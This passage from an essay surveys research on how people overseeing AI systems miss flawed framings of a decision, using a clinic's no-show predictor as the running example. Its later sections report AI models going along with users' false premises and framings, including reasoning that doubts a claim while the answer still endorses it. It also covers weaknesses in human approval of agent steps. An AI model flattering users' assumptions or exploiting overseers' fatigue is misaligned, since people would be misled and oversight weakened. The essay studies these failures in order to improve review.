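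The order of advice may matter less for framing errors than these studies suggest. If the receptionist has to write down her own prediction before she sees the system's, she will think harder about whether the patient will come, and she may well catch a false alarm. But she is still predicting attendance, and neither her answer nor the system's mentions a taxi. Recording a view first protects a reviewer's independence only on the question she is given. The case for it is stronger if she records what she thinks the decision is for, but none of these experiments asked people to do that.

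### What explanations explain

Designers often respond to overreliance by adding an explanation. The clinic's system might display "missed three of the last five visits, lives nine miles away" beside a flag, so the receptionist can see why it predicts that the patient will be absent. But that explanation can be accurate and complete without showing her why the clinic predicts absences rather than which patients would come if offered help.

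An explanation may still reveal part of the frame by accident. A receptionist who keeps reading "nine miles away" might start to wonder about buses, and a hotline worker who learns that an old prison term counts towards a score can object to its use. Such explanations are more likely to expose doubtful evidence than a doubtful target or a missing option.

Experiments have mostly tested whether explanations help people reject wrong AI outputs. In the half of their study involving the general public, Xu and colleagues showed each person 12 photographs and asked whether each was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The AI system misclassified two of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some people also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

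| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the system was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the system's prediction was correct also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, the written explanation raises overall accuracy if the system is right more than about 58 per cent of the time (6.5 divided by the sum of 4.8 and 6.5). The system in the experiment was right 83 per cent of the time, and overall accuracy was higher with the written explanation than with the bare prediction, though the overall differences between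 explanation types were not statistically significant.

This calculation is worrying when the framing is wrong. A system with the wrong target can still be right about that target nearly every time, and a persuasive explanation scores best under those conditions. Anyone who tests explanations by the accuracy of the final answers would conclude that the clinic should add them.

The experiment also framed the decision as a choice between melanoma and a mole, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect how people really judge whether a spot needs medical attention. Someone whose spot was neither would have no correct option, and none of the accuracy figures could show that.

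Physicians in the same study lost almost no accuracy when the system was wrong, whatever explanation they saw. Their unaided accuracy was only 11.5 per cent, so it had little room to fall, though Xu and colleagues interpret the result as resilience. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because a larger share of the students than of the physicians were deferential on the same task.

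### Support that is real but beside the point

Citations are a kind of explanation that people can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians dermatology questions and a system called CORA, whose answers link to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then kept or changed the original response. With CORA, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The researchers studied the errors CORA made by itself and did not plant any.

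| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases, even though they had written down their own view first. But the researchers did not randomly assign whether a source seemed supportive. A physician who was already unsure of her answer might have been more likely both to see support in the source and to switch, so the gap between 92 and 35 per cent may overstate the citations' effect.

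With a frame error, the evidence often does support the answer. The hospital's insurance claims supported its predictions of cost, and the clinic's records show that a flagged patient tends to stay away. A reviewer who asks whether the evidence backs the answer will correctly say yes. Chanda's result suggests that such support makes people more willing to accept an answer. The 35 per cent figure doesn't apply to frame errors, however, because those physicians already had a right answer to defend. A reviewer using the wrong frame usually has no other answer to defend, since she hasn't asked the other question.

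Explanations help under some conditions. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that they reduce overreliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. Explanations in the terms of the field can also help experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9 per cent with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Pictures of what the system attended to are a less reliable safeguard. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Both studies measured errors in the diagnosis.

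Frames rarely meet the condition that checking be easy. A doctor can open a guideline and see whether it recommends the drug, but researchers needed the scores, claims and medical records of nearly 50,000 people to show that cost was a poor target for finding sick patients. Some frame errors are easier to expose, and adding the line "this score predicts spending" to the screen would take almost no effort. However, the explanations in these experiments covered only individual predictions.

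### Approving the steps of a settled plan

When an AI agent does the work, a person reviews a plan and then the individual steps that carry it out. Suppose the clinic tells an agent to reduce empty slots next month. The agent proposes to rank patients by their attendance, draft double bookings and text everyone affected, and the manager approves the plan. The agent then asks permission forty times, for steps such as opening a database, booking a second patient at 10.15 or sending a message. Each request makes sense given the plan. When a patient texts back "no bus", the manager's screen still shows only the next booking to approve, with no prompt to reconsider the plan.

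*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at set points. Mitchell and colleagues describe how a user who tries to approve every action has to judge each request while remembering the agent's goal, its earlier actions and the rest of its plan. After many requests, the user stops paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue. Their position paper presents no new data, and the failures it lists are mostly harmful or mistaken actions, which are output errors. Fatigue should make frame errors harder to notice too, but even a perfectly alert manager could still miss the frame error here, because none of the forty requests is about taxis.

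The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show that developers do much of their thinking before an agent starts. They draft plans with it, break the work into small pieces and challenge its proposals. One described asking an agent why it had proposed two classes, a way of organising code, when one might be enough. This planning gives them a better chance to correct a frame than the hospital doctors had. But once the plan was in place, several treated it as an accurate representation of the work. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between.

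Many developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the specification captured what the designer really wanted. That condition assumes the framing is already right. Tests written from a specification show whether the code meets it, so they will pass even if the specification describes the wrong product. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their results were similar, but both results could reflect the same framing error in the prompt.

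These interviews don't show how people approve the steps of long tasks, because the developers mostly delegated small tasks and rarely watched an agent work. The developers also reported their own habits, and the researchers did not plant errors to test which ones those habits would catch.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to a test. It followed 36 people overseeing agents whose work contained silent defects, which are output errors that cause no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. If people don't look for the evidence that would expose a faulty answer, they seem unlikely to look for evidence about the question, and that evidence may lie outside the task. This is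 only a reasonable guess, because someone who is poor at testing code may be good at asking what it is for.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of steps, participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Of the studies cited here, this one comes closest to an experiment on frames, and its result is discouraging. But it measured errors in answering set questions, so it doesn't show whether people would object to an assumption that made the whole task pointless.

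People may also underestimate how hard such failures are to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who thought a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than participants who had experienced it did. Those who had experienced it had also noticed it, so their experience is a poor guide to failures that nobody notices. The study collected accounts and ratings, and did not plant errors to test whether participants noticed them.

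Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers may use approvals to train the next version of an agent. If a tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim, the training rewards such plans, and the next agent produces more of them. The training then contains a frame error, because approval is a poor proxy for careful scrutiny. The paper presents no measurements of this feedback loop in a deployed system.

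Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing AI weakens the skills it requires. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who noted in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice when they have to step in. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise. To notice a framing error, overseers need to know the work well enough to see what the system leaves out. The Allegheny hotline is a partial counterexample, since many of its screeners saw the mismatch although some had never worked without the tool. But they still spoke to the callers themselves. If an agent took the calls, they would lose much of the information they could compare with the score.

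## Which review procedures bring out doubts about the frame, and how well do they work?

Some of the Allegheny screeners noticed, without being asked to look, that the score didn't match their own question, but an organisation can't count on that. Since the 1960s, planners, psychologists and intelligence analysts have devised procedures that prompt people to doubt a plan or conclusion, mostly without AI systems in mind. Researchers have tested several of these procedures, variously measuring whether the final answer was right, how many objections people raised, how good the objections were, or how confident people felt. A procedure can do well on any of these measures even if everyone is still answering the wrong question.

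### Answering before the system does

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes reviewers think for themselves when they make a decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI advice, a common version has reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's, so that the system's answer doesn't become the starting point for their thinking.

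In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an early online test with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was right about 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before the suggestion appeared.

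| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. These averages imply that people with a forcing step probably did a little worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent against 72. The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment isn't evidence that answering first works better than simply waiting. Participants found the forcing versions more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from them.

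The AI's mistakes in this experiment resemble leaving out an option. The AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so the on-screen list of ingredients omitted it. But the ingredient was visible in the photograph, and the menu still offered it. The goal of cutting carbohydrates was also fixed, and someone who needed to eat less salt had no way to say so.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent and less encouraging trial, in which 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Participants were told that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. During the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90 per cent on the first ten recordings to 60 per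 cent on the next ten, 50 per cent on the third ten and zero on the last ten. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't help. In the last block, people who did so got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, that gap on its own could easily be due to chance, so the trial is only weak evidence that answering first does harm.

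The answer-first group's first answers stayed about as accurate in the last block as they had been at the start. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, its answer differed from a participant's only when the participant was right, so anyone who switched gave up a correct answer. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell although the accuracy of those answers didn't, so Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that participants had come to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

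Six of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the system was failing, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. As an extra warning, the researchers had paired each sound in the last block with a picture from a different recording. This matters for frames because a badly chosen target, like a failing system, shows up as a pattern across cases, and the participants were judging one case at a time. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such patterns.

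It isn't clear why forcing helped with meals but not with heart sounds. One possible reason is that someone who sees pasta in a photograph can be certain the AI missed it, while a faint murmur leaves room for doubt. If so, recording a first answer protects people mainly when they already have good reason to trust that answer.

Another approach is to tell reviewers which answers to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians who had AI training. They reviewed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average of three other language models. That group scored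 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so we can't tell which one helped.

The traffic light rates answers. At the clinic, it would show green for nearly every correct prediction of an absence, which might make the receptionist even less likely to think about taxis. (Whether an AI system could challenge the question itself is a separate matter.)

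All three trials measured output accuracy, so they don't show what would happen if reviewers recorded their own statement of the problem as well as an answer. If the receptionist writes "we double-book so that more people get treated" before opening the list of flags, she has something to compare with the system's target. In the heart-sound trial, people gave up correct first answers after seeing the system's recommendation. A reviewer might likewise adjust her statement of the purpose until it matches what the system does, so it would be sensible to keep her original wording.

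### Writing down what the plan takes for granted

Ian Mitroff, one of the scholars who took up the error of the third kind, and Richard Mason developed a procedure called strategic assumption surfacing and testing to bring out premises so widely shared that nobody mentions them. They described it in *Challenging Strategic Planning Assumptions* (1981). An organisation first groups people who think alike, so that the groups differ from one another as much as possible. Each group lists everyone who can affect its preferred plan or be affected by it, and writes down what it must assume about each of them for the plan to work. It then rates each assumption for importance and certainty. Finally, the groups debate the assumptions that are important but uncertain, and decide what they need to find out.

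In one of their cases, groups of managers at a drug company disagreed about how to price a product that faced cheaper generic competition. They turned out to be making different assumptions about whether doctors cared about price. Arguing about the price had led nowhere, but the company could investigate whether doctors cared about it. The case shows how the procedure works, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the managers would have discovered their different assumptions anyway.

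Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, looked at a wider set of choices. In *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), he proposed twelve questions about where a plan draws its boundaries. In simplified wording, they are:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? What is the purpose? How do we measure improvement? |
| Power | Who can change that measure? What resources do they control? What is outside their control? |
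| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? What expertise do we use? What makes us think the plan will succeed? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? How can those people challenge the plan? Whose view of the world does it rest on? |

People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be, then compare the answers to find mismatches. At the clinic, improvement is measured by the share of slots filled, but the receptionist may think it ought to be measured by the share of patients who get treatment. Hospital managers who answered the same question about the care-management software would have had to write "predicted cost" next to something like "how ill the patient is".

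A person answering the questions alone may give the same answer twice, because her idea of how things ought to be comes from the frame she is meant to question. The finance manager, for example, could sincerely write "the share of slots filled" in both columns. Ulrich wanted people, including those without expert status, to be able to argue openly about a plan's boundaries, but he did not claim that his questions would settle their differences. Open argument is about as much as a review can achieve when the purpose is in dispute.

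*Winning Decisions* (Russo and Schoemaker, 2002) describes a frame audit meant to counter frame blindness. People set out what their frame emphasises and leaves out, how they measure success and what they compare results with. They then ask others how they see the issue, and consider whether a newer frame would fit better. Asking others is the most useful part for a reviewer who can't see past her own frame. At the clinic, she would ask patients why they miss appointments.

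The support for Ulrich's questions and the frame audit comes mainly from case studies and practical examples, which seldom include reviews that found nothing. The fault-tree experiments offer some indirect support, since they suggest that people need help to think of what a list leaves out. A question such as "who speaks for people who are affected?" may provide that help. But the questions won't prompt a reviewer to look for a gap that none of them covers, and a reviewer who has answered all twelve may feel surer than she should that nothing is missing.

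### Assigned opponents and real ones

Mason and Mitroff's debate comes from dialectical inquiry, which Mason introduced in 1969. One group presents a plan, and another uses the same data to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The two groups argue until they agree which assumptions to keep. In devil's advocacy, which is simpler, somebody criticises the plan without having to offer a better one, and the planners then revise the original. Both procedures are meant to stop a group from accepting a plan just because nobody wants to object.

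In a 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an unchallenged expert recommendation. The results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. The experimenters usually measured the quality of decisions on a task they had set, which is closer to measuring output accuracy than to measuring whether people find frame errors.

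A 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan is more relevant to frames because they also scored the assumptions that people brought to light. Groups of business students worked on a company case. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations and assumptions than discussion aimed at consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. This makes sense because a critic can attack a plan's details without questioning its premises, while someone who has to build a rival plan needs different premises. Groups that sought consensus were more satisfied and more willing to work together again, which may matter to an office that repeats the exercise every few months.

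An assigned critic is also playing a role, and seems to help less than a sincere one. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really held a minority view. The sincere dissenters led others to produce more solutions, and more original ones, than any version of the devil's advocate the researchers tried. In a companion study, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to come up with further arguments for their original position, perhaps because they felt that they had dealt with the opposition once they had listened to it. Nemeth's team counted and rated thoughts and solutions, not frame errors, but a reviewer needs original solutions when the right option is missing from the screen.

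Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than someone who believes the objection. An organisation can't make someone dissent sincerely, but it can choose whom to ask. The clinic's switchboard operator, who hears patients explain why they missed earlier visits, is more likely to have a real objection than a colleague taking a turn as devil's advocate. The Allegheny office already had sincere dissenters, including the screener who pointed out that the county's own actions affected the score, so a rota of devil's advocates would have added little there.

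### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem asks people to imagine that a plan has failed, which brings out doubts they already have but keep to themselves. In the procedure described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially ones they would normally be too polite to mention. Each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

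The procedure is meant to counter two problems. People who have invested a lot in a plan don't want to hear that it might fail, and those with doubts don't want to seem disloyal. Making failure part of the exercise gives participants the job of finding reasons for it. A report by the American National Academies makes a similar point about debiasing in general: people readily find reasons for the explanation they favour, but they can produce contrary reasons if required to.

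In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. During the premortem, a man who had been silent throughout the long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. A premortem should work best in cases like this, where the plan has a false premise and someone in the room knows it.

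The evidence for premortems is weaker than enthusiasts suggest. Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for outcomes by 30 per cent. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that people in the study produced about 30 per cent more reasons, and that the study didn't assess how good those reasons were. The increase came from treating the event as certain. The extra reasons are more useful if at least one concerns the frame itself than if they all concern details within it.

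Collins describes two further tests. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak and compared five ways of evaluating it. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. But when the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence might lead a reviewer to reconsider a frame, but fixing a few problems within that frame might reassure her again. The result doesn't show whether either change in confidence was justified.

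Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment comes closer to measuring what matters here. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to about 20 teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. Teams that used the premortem found more risks that scored highly on both measures than teams that brainstormed, and they proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying serious problems that people had missed in the real case behind the scenario.

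This is good evidence that a premortem can help knowledgeable people see what a plan leaves out. But everyone accepted that the torpedo should have the new fuse, and the teams were looking for what might go wrong along the way. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems carried out over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and reported that the premortems had greatly improved the identification of risks. The goals of those projects had also been settled beforehand, and the reviewers were judging a method their own site used.

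The wording of the imagined failure probably affects which causes people think of. If the leader tells the clinic's staff that double-booking has failed, they may think of crowded waiting rooms and bad predictions, because double-booking usually fails in those ways. If the leader instead says that every prediction was right and patients still went without care, that rules out output errors, and the staff have to look for other causes. None of the tests above used such a wording, so its advantage is a guess based on how the procedure works.

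Premortems can also carry political risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used them in government, warn that the results may leak, that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan, and that it can drag on as people search in vain for a risk-free plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This may encourage frankness, but without a record, people overseeing an AI system would find it hard to compare one doubt with the next.

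### Comparing explanations side by side

Richards Heuer, who worked for the Central Intelligence Agency, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses for analysts who settle on one explanation and then look for evidence that supports it. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, list its eight steps. The analyst identifies all the possible hypotheses, lists the evidence, and marks in a table whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses and provisionally favours the one with the least evidence against it. She then checks how far her conclusion depends on a few critical items, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and names future events that would suggest she was wrong.

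The clinic could use the method to explain why flagged patients stay away. Suppose it has three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | They forget | They are unreliable | They can't get here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their absences began in spring | − | − | + |
| Most confirmed by phone the day before | − | + | + |
| They miss mornings and afternoons alike | + | + | + |

The last row fits every hypothesis, so the analyst removes it. Forgetfulness then has two marks against it, unreliability has one, and the lack of transport has none. But if nobody had thought of transport, the table would have had only two columns, and unreliability would have had the fewest marks against it however carefully the analyst filled them in.

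Controlled tests of the method have mostly been disappointing. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which half of 50 intelligence analysts learned and used the method. Those analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their judgements were less consistent. However, 80 per cent of the analysts without the method arranged the information in a similar table on their own, which weakens the comparison. In another trial, with 191 law students, the method made no difference to which questions they asked or how guilty they thought a suspect was. Only about a third of those who had learned the method reported using the table.

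Dhami and her co-authors then tested the table's layout. They gave 161 university students and staff two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, either as text or in one of two tables. The table with a row for each hypothesis reduced confirmation bias, which here meant choosing a hypothesis only because of the evidence for it, but the standard table, with a column for each hypothesis, didn't. Reading along a row may make it easier to take in all the evidence on one hypothesis before comparing it with another. If the result holds up, swapping the rows and columns is an easy improvement. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts didn't show the bias, so the method may address a problem that many analysts don't have.

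Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment involved 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess the credibility of witnesses. Each participant was told that the defence, the court or the alleged victim's lawyer had hired them, and then read an ambiguous account of alleged child abuse. Those hired by the defence gave more weight to evidence against the allegation than those hired by the victim's lawyer. Using the method made no significant difference to the evidence people chose or to how credible they found the allegation. However, German courts already require such experts to consider alternative hypotheses, and the comparison group was reminded of this. The experiment therefore tested what the table adds for people already trying to consider alternatives.

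Otzipka and Volbert do cite studies in which the method reduced confirmation bias among laypeople or helped users judge which evidence was informative. But for frames, a more basic problem is that in the trial with 50 analysts, the layout experiment and the study of witness credibility, researchers gave participants the hypotheses. Participants didn't have to identify the possibilities themselves, which is the part of the method most likely to reveal a wrong frame. These tests measured how people weigh the explanations they are given, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would prompt a reviewer to add a missing one.

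*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* describes how intelligence agencies habitually adopt such techniques because they seem good, as if that showed they worked. The warning applies equally to Ulrich's questions and the frame audit. Neither has had disappointing trial results so far, partly because they have been tested so little.

### A review at the clinic

The clinic can combine parts of these procedures in a review that takes about an hour. The review includes imagining a failure because of the torpedo experiment. Schweiger's experiment gives some support for writing down assumptions, and Nemeth's results support asking someone who may really disagree. The review leaves out Heuer's table of competing hypotheses but keeps his idea of naming in advance what would show that the conclusion is wrong. No trial supports stating the purpose first, but it takes only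 two minutes. The same frame applies to all 20 of the day's flags, so the receptionist needs to do the review every few months rather than every morning.

Here is how the review might go.

| Step | What the receptionist writes | Does the doubt appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening the list, state what the decision is for | "To stop slots going to waste" | No. She has described what the system does |
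| Imagine that double-booking has failed | "Two people came for one slot. The predictions got worse" | No. Both problems are inside the frame |
| Imagine that every prediction was right and patients still went without care | "The same people kept missing, and we kept giving their slots away" | Yes, but vaguely |
| List what must be true of the people affected, and rate each item | "Flagged patients won't come whatever we do. Important, and I'm not sure" | Yes, as a claim she can check |
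| Ask someone who may disagree | The switchboard operator: "Lots of them tell me there's no bus" | Yes, with a reason to believe it |
| Decide what would settle it, then look | "If three or more of yesterday's 16 had no way to get here, we're asking the wrong question." She finds nine | Yes, with evidence |

At the end, she can report one fault in the target and another in the options. Her finding doesn't show that taxis are worth the money. That depends on what they cost and which purpose the clinic puts first.

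The doubt could have failed to appear at several points. If the review had stopped after the ordinary premortem, the receptionist would have had only a list of improvements to double-booking. She might have rated "flagged patients won't come whatever we do" as certain, since the patients she flags do stay away. The finance manager, if asked instead of the switchboard operator, could have replied that the slots were full and the system was working. If the operator had never made notes, there would have been nothing to count.

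These chances multiply. Suppose the vague doubt is written down half the time, the receptionist rates the right assumption as uncertain 80 per cent of the time, she asks somebody with relevant knowledge 70 per cent of the time, and usable notes exist 80 per cent of the time. All four then go well about 22 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). The figures are invented, but they show why a review made up of sensible steps can still miss most frame errors. It would still catch far more than a reviewer who misses 95 per cent of them. The clinic could also rely less on one person by having the operator write her own list of assumptions before she sees the receptionist's.

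The review will raise false alarms too. The receptionist might also list the assumption that a doctor can see both patients if both turn up, spend an hour checking it, and find that the doctors manage well. That is a lot of time in a busy clinic. Rating the assumptions helps to save time, because she only has to check the important ones she is unsure about.

At the hospital that ranked patients by cost, the same review would probably have ended with a request for data. A doctor who imagined sick patients going without help even though every cost prediction was right might have written that some of the sickest never reached the top of the list. To check this, the doctors would have needed the comparison across patients that they lacked. In Robodebt, the list of assumptions would have included "people earn the same amount every fortnight", which anyone who had worked irregular shifts could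 have disputed. But some officials already knew of the legal problem, so they would have learned little from the review.

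## Can an AI system help people question the frame?

The receptionist's review could have failed if she had asked the wrong colleague. A language model is always available, and an organisation could have one check every plan. To help with a frame error, the model would have to notice that the plan rests on something false or propose a better question, and somebody would then have to take the point seriously. A model can reject a false premise without being able to propose a better question, and a busy manager can ignore a good suggestion.

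### Noticing a false premise

Many questions contain a presupposition, a claim that the question takes for granted. "Why are our unreliable patients missing appointments?" presupposes that the patients are unreliable. Language models often answer as if the presupposition were true, like the people who told researchers how many animals Moses took on the Ark.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested six models in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. It presented each claim in five ways, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article, with citations, that supported the claim. It also compared each model with and without "reasoning", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. With reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of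 the false claims, which was only somewhat better than without it. When the request demanded an article, they failed to challenge 37 to 70 per cent.

The researchers then read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57 per cent of them, the written reasoning contained some doubt, but the final answer still supported the claim. So a manager who asks for a report showing that double-booking gets more patients treated is making the riskiest kind of request.

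Some newer models do much better on related tests. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench has 100 nonsense prompts, some of which, according to Steel, refer to plausible frameworks that don't exist. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time. In later results from Arena, the rate of clear rejection ranged from 2 to 91 per cent across 88 configurations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top. On Anthropic's own test of false premises, as reproduced in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 about 57 per cent. But a frame error is rarely nonsense. Double-booking, for example, is a sensible plan, and only the switchboard's notes contradict its premise.

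A model that rejects more false premises may also reject more true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found this trade-off in almost every setting they tried. They traced it to the step in which a model judges whether each premise is true. The first two rows of the table show how well Gemini 3 Flash judged premises with web search. The last two rows apply those rates to 1,000 premises, 130 of them false, because about 13 per cent of the real chatbot questions they sampled contained a false premise.

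| | Questions about cancer | Questions built from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| False premises rejected | 96% | 94% |
| True premises accepted | 31% | 76% |
| Correct alarms per 1,000 premises | 125 | 122 |
| False alarms per 1,000 premises | 600 | 206 |

On the cancer questions, only 17 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A reviewer who picked premises at random would do nearly as well, at 13 per cent. On the other set, 37 per cent would be correct, which might be worth a reviewer's time if each alarm were quick to check. (Patients' questions may contain more false premises than chatbot questions in general, which would improve the first figure.)

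Depending on how it is asked, a model can also accept too much or reject too much. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, whether questions from an internet forum were sound. Its average score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with a false premise, so it called nearly everything sound. When Wang and her co-authors had the same model check individual premises from the Wikidata set, without outside evidence, it rejected 92 per cent of the false ones and 74 per cent of the true ones. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but in neither did the model show much ability to tell good premises from bad. Telling a model to be more critical may make it object more often without improving its objections.

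A system's stated confidence is no substitute for questioning the frame. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, signals of five models' confidence in their answers did little or no better than chance at identifying questions with a false premise. So a clinic that sends only low-confidence predictions to a human would have little reason to expect frame errors among them.

### Going along with the user's framing

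These tests use premises that somebody can look up, but many frames rest on something more debatable. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called ELEPHANT for such cases. Among other behaviours, it measures whether a model accepts the framing, which means adopting a user's problematic assumptions without question. In one example, somebody who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for doing so, while a human adviser replied that the fear was normal and valuable.

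Across about 3,000 requests for personal advice, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent of their responses, compared with 60 per cent for people. People also give bad advice, so their rate isn't an ideal, but the gap is large. The researchers found no sign that the preference data used to train such models directly caused the gap. In three datasets where people or an AI model had compared responses, the preferred ones were more emotionally validating and less direct, but no more likely to accept the user's framing.

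In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated part of the test on newer models. They used 1,000 Reddit posts from people who had asked whether they were in the wrong and were told by other users that they were. Each model responded to the posts through both its chat website and its API, the connection software developers use.

| Accepted the user's framing | API | Chat website |
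|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 62.8% | 92.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 63.1% |

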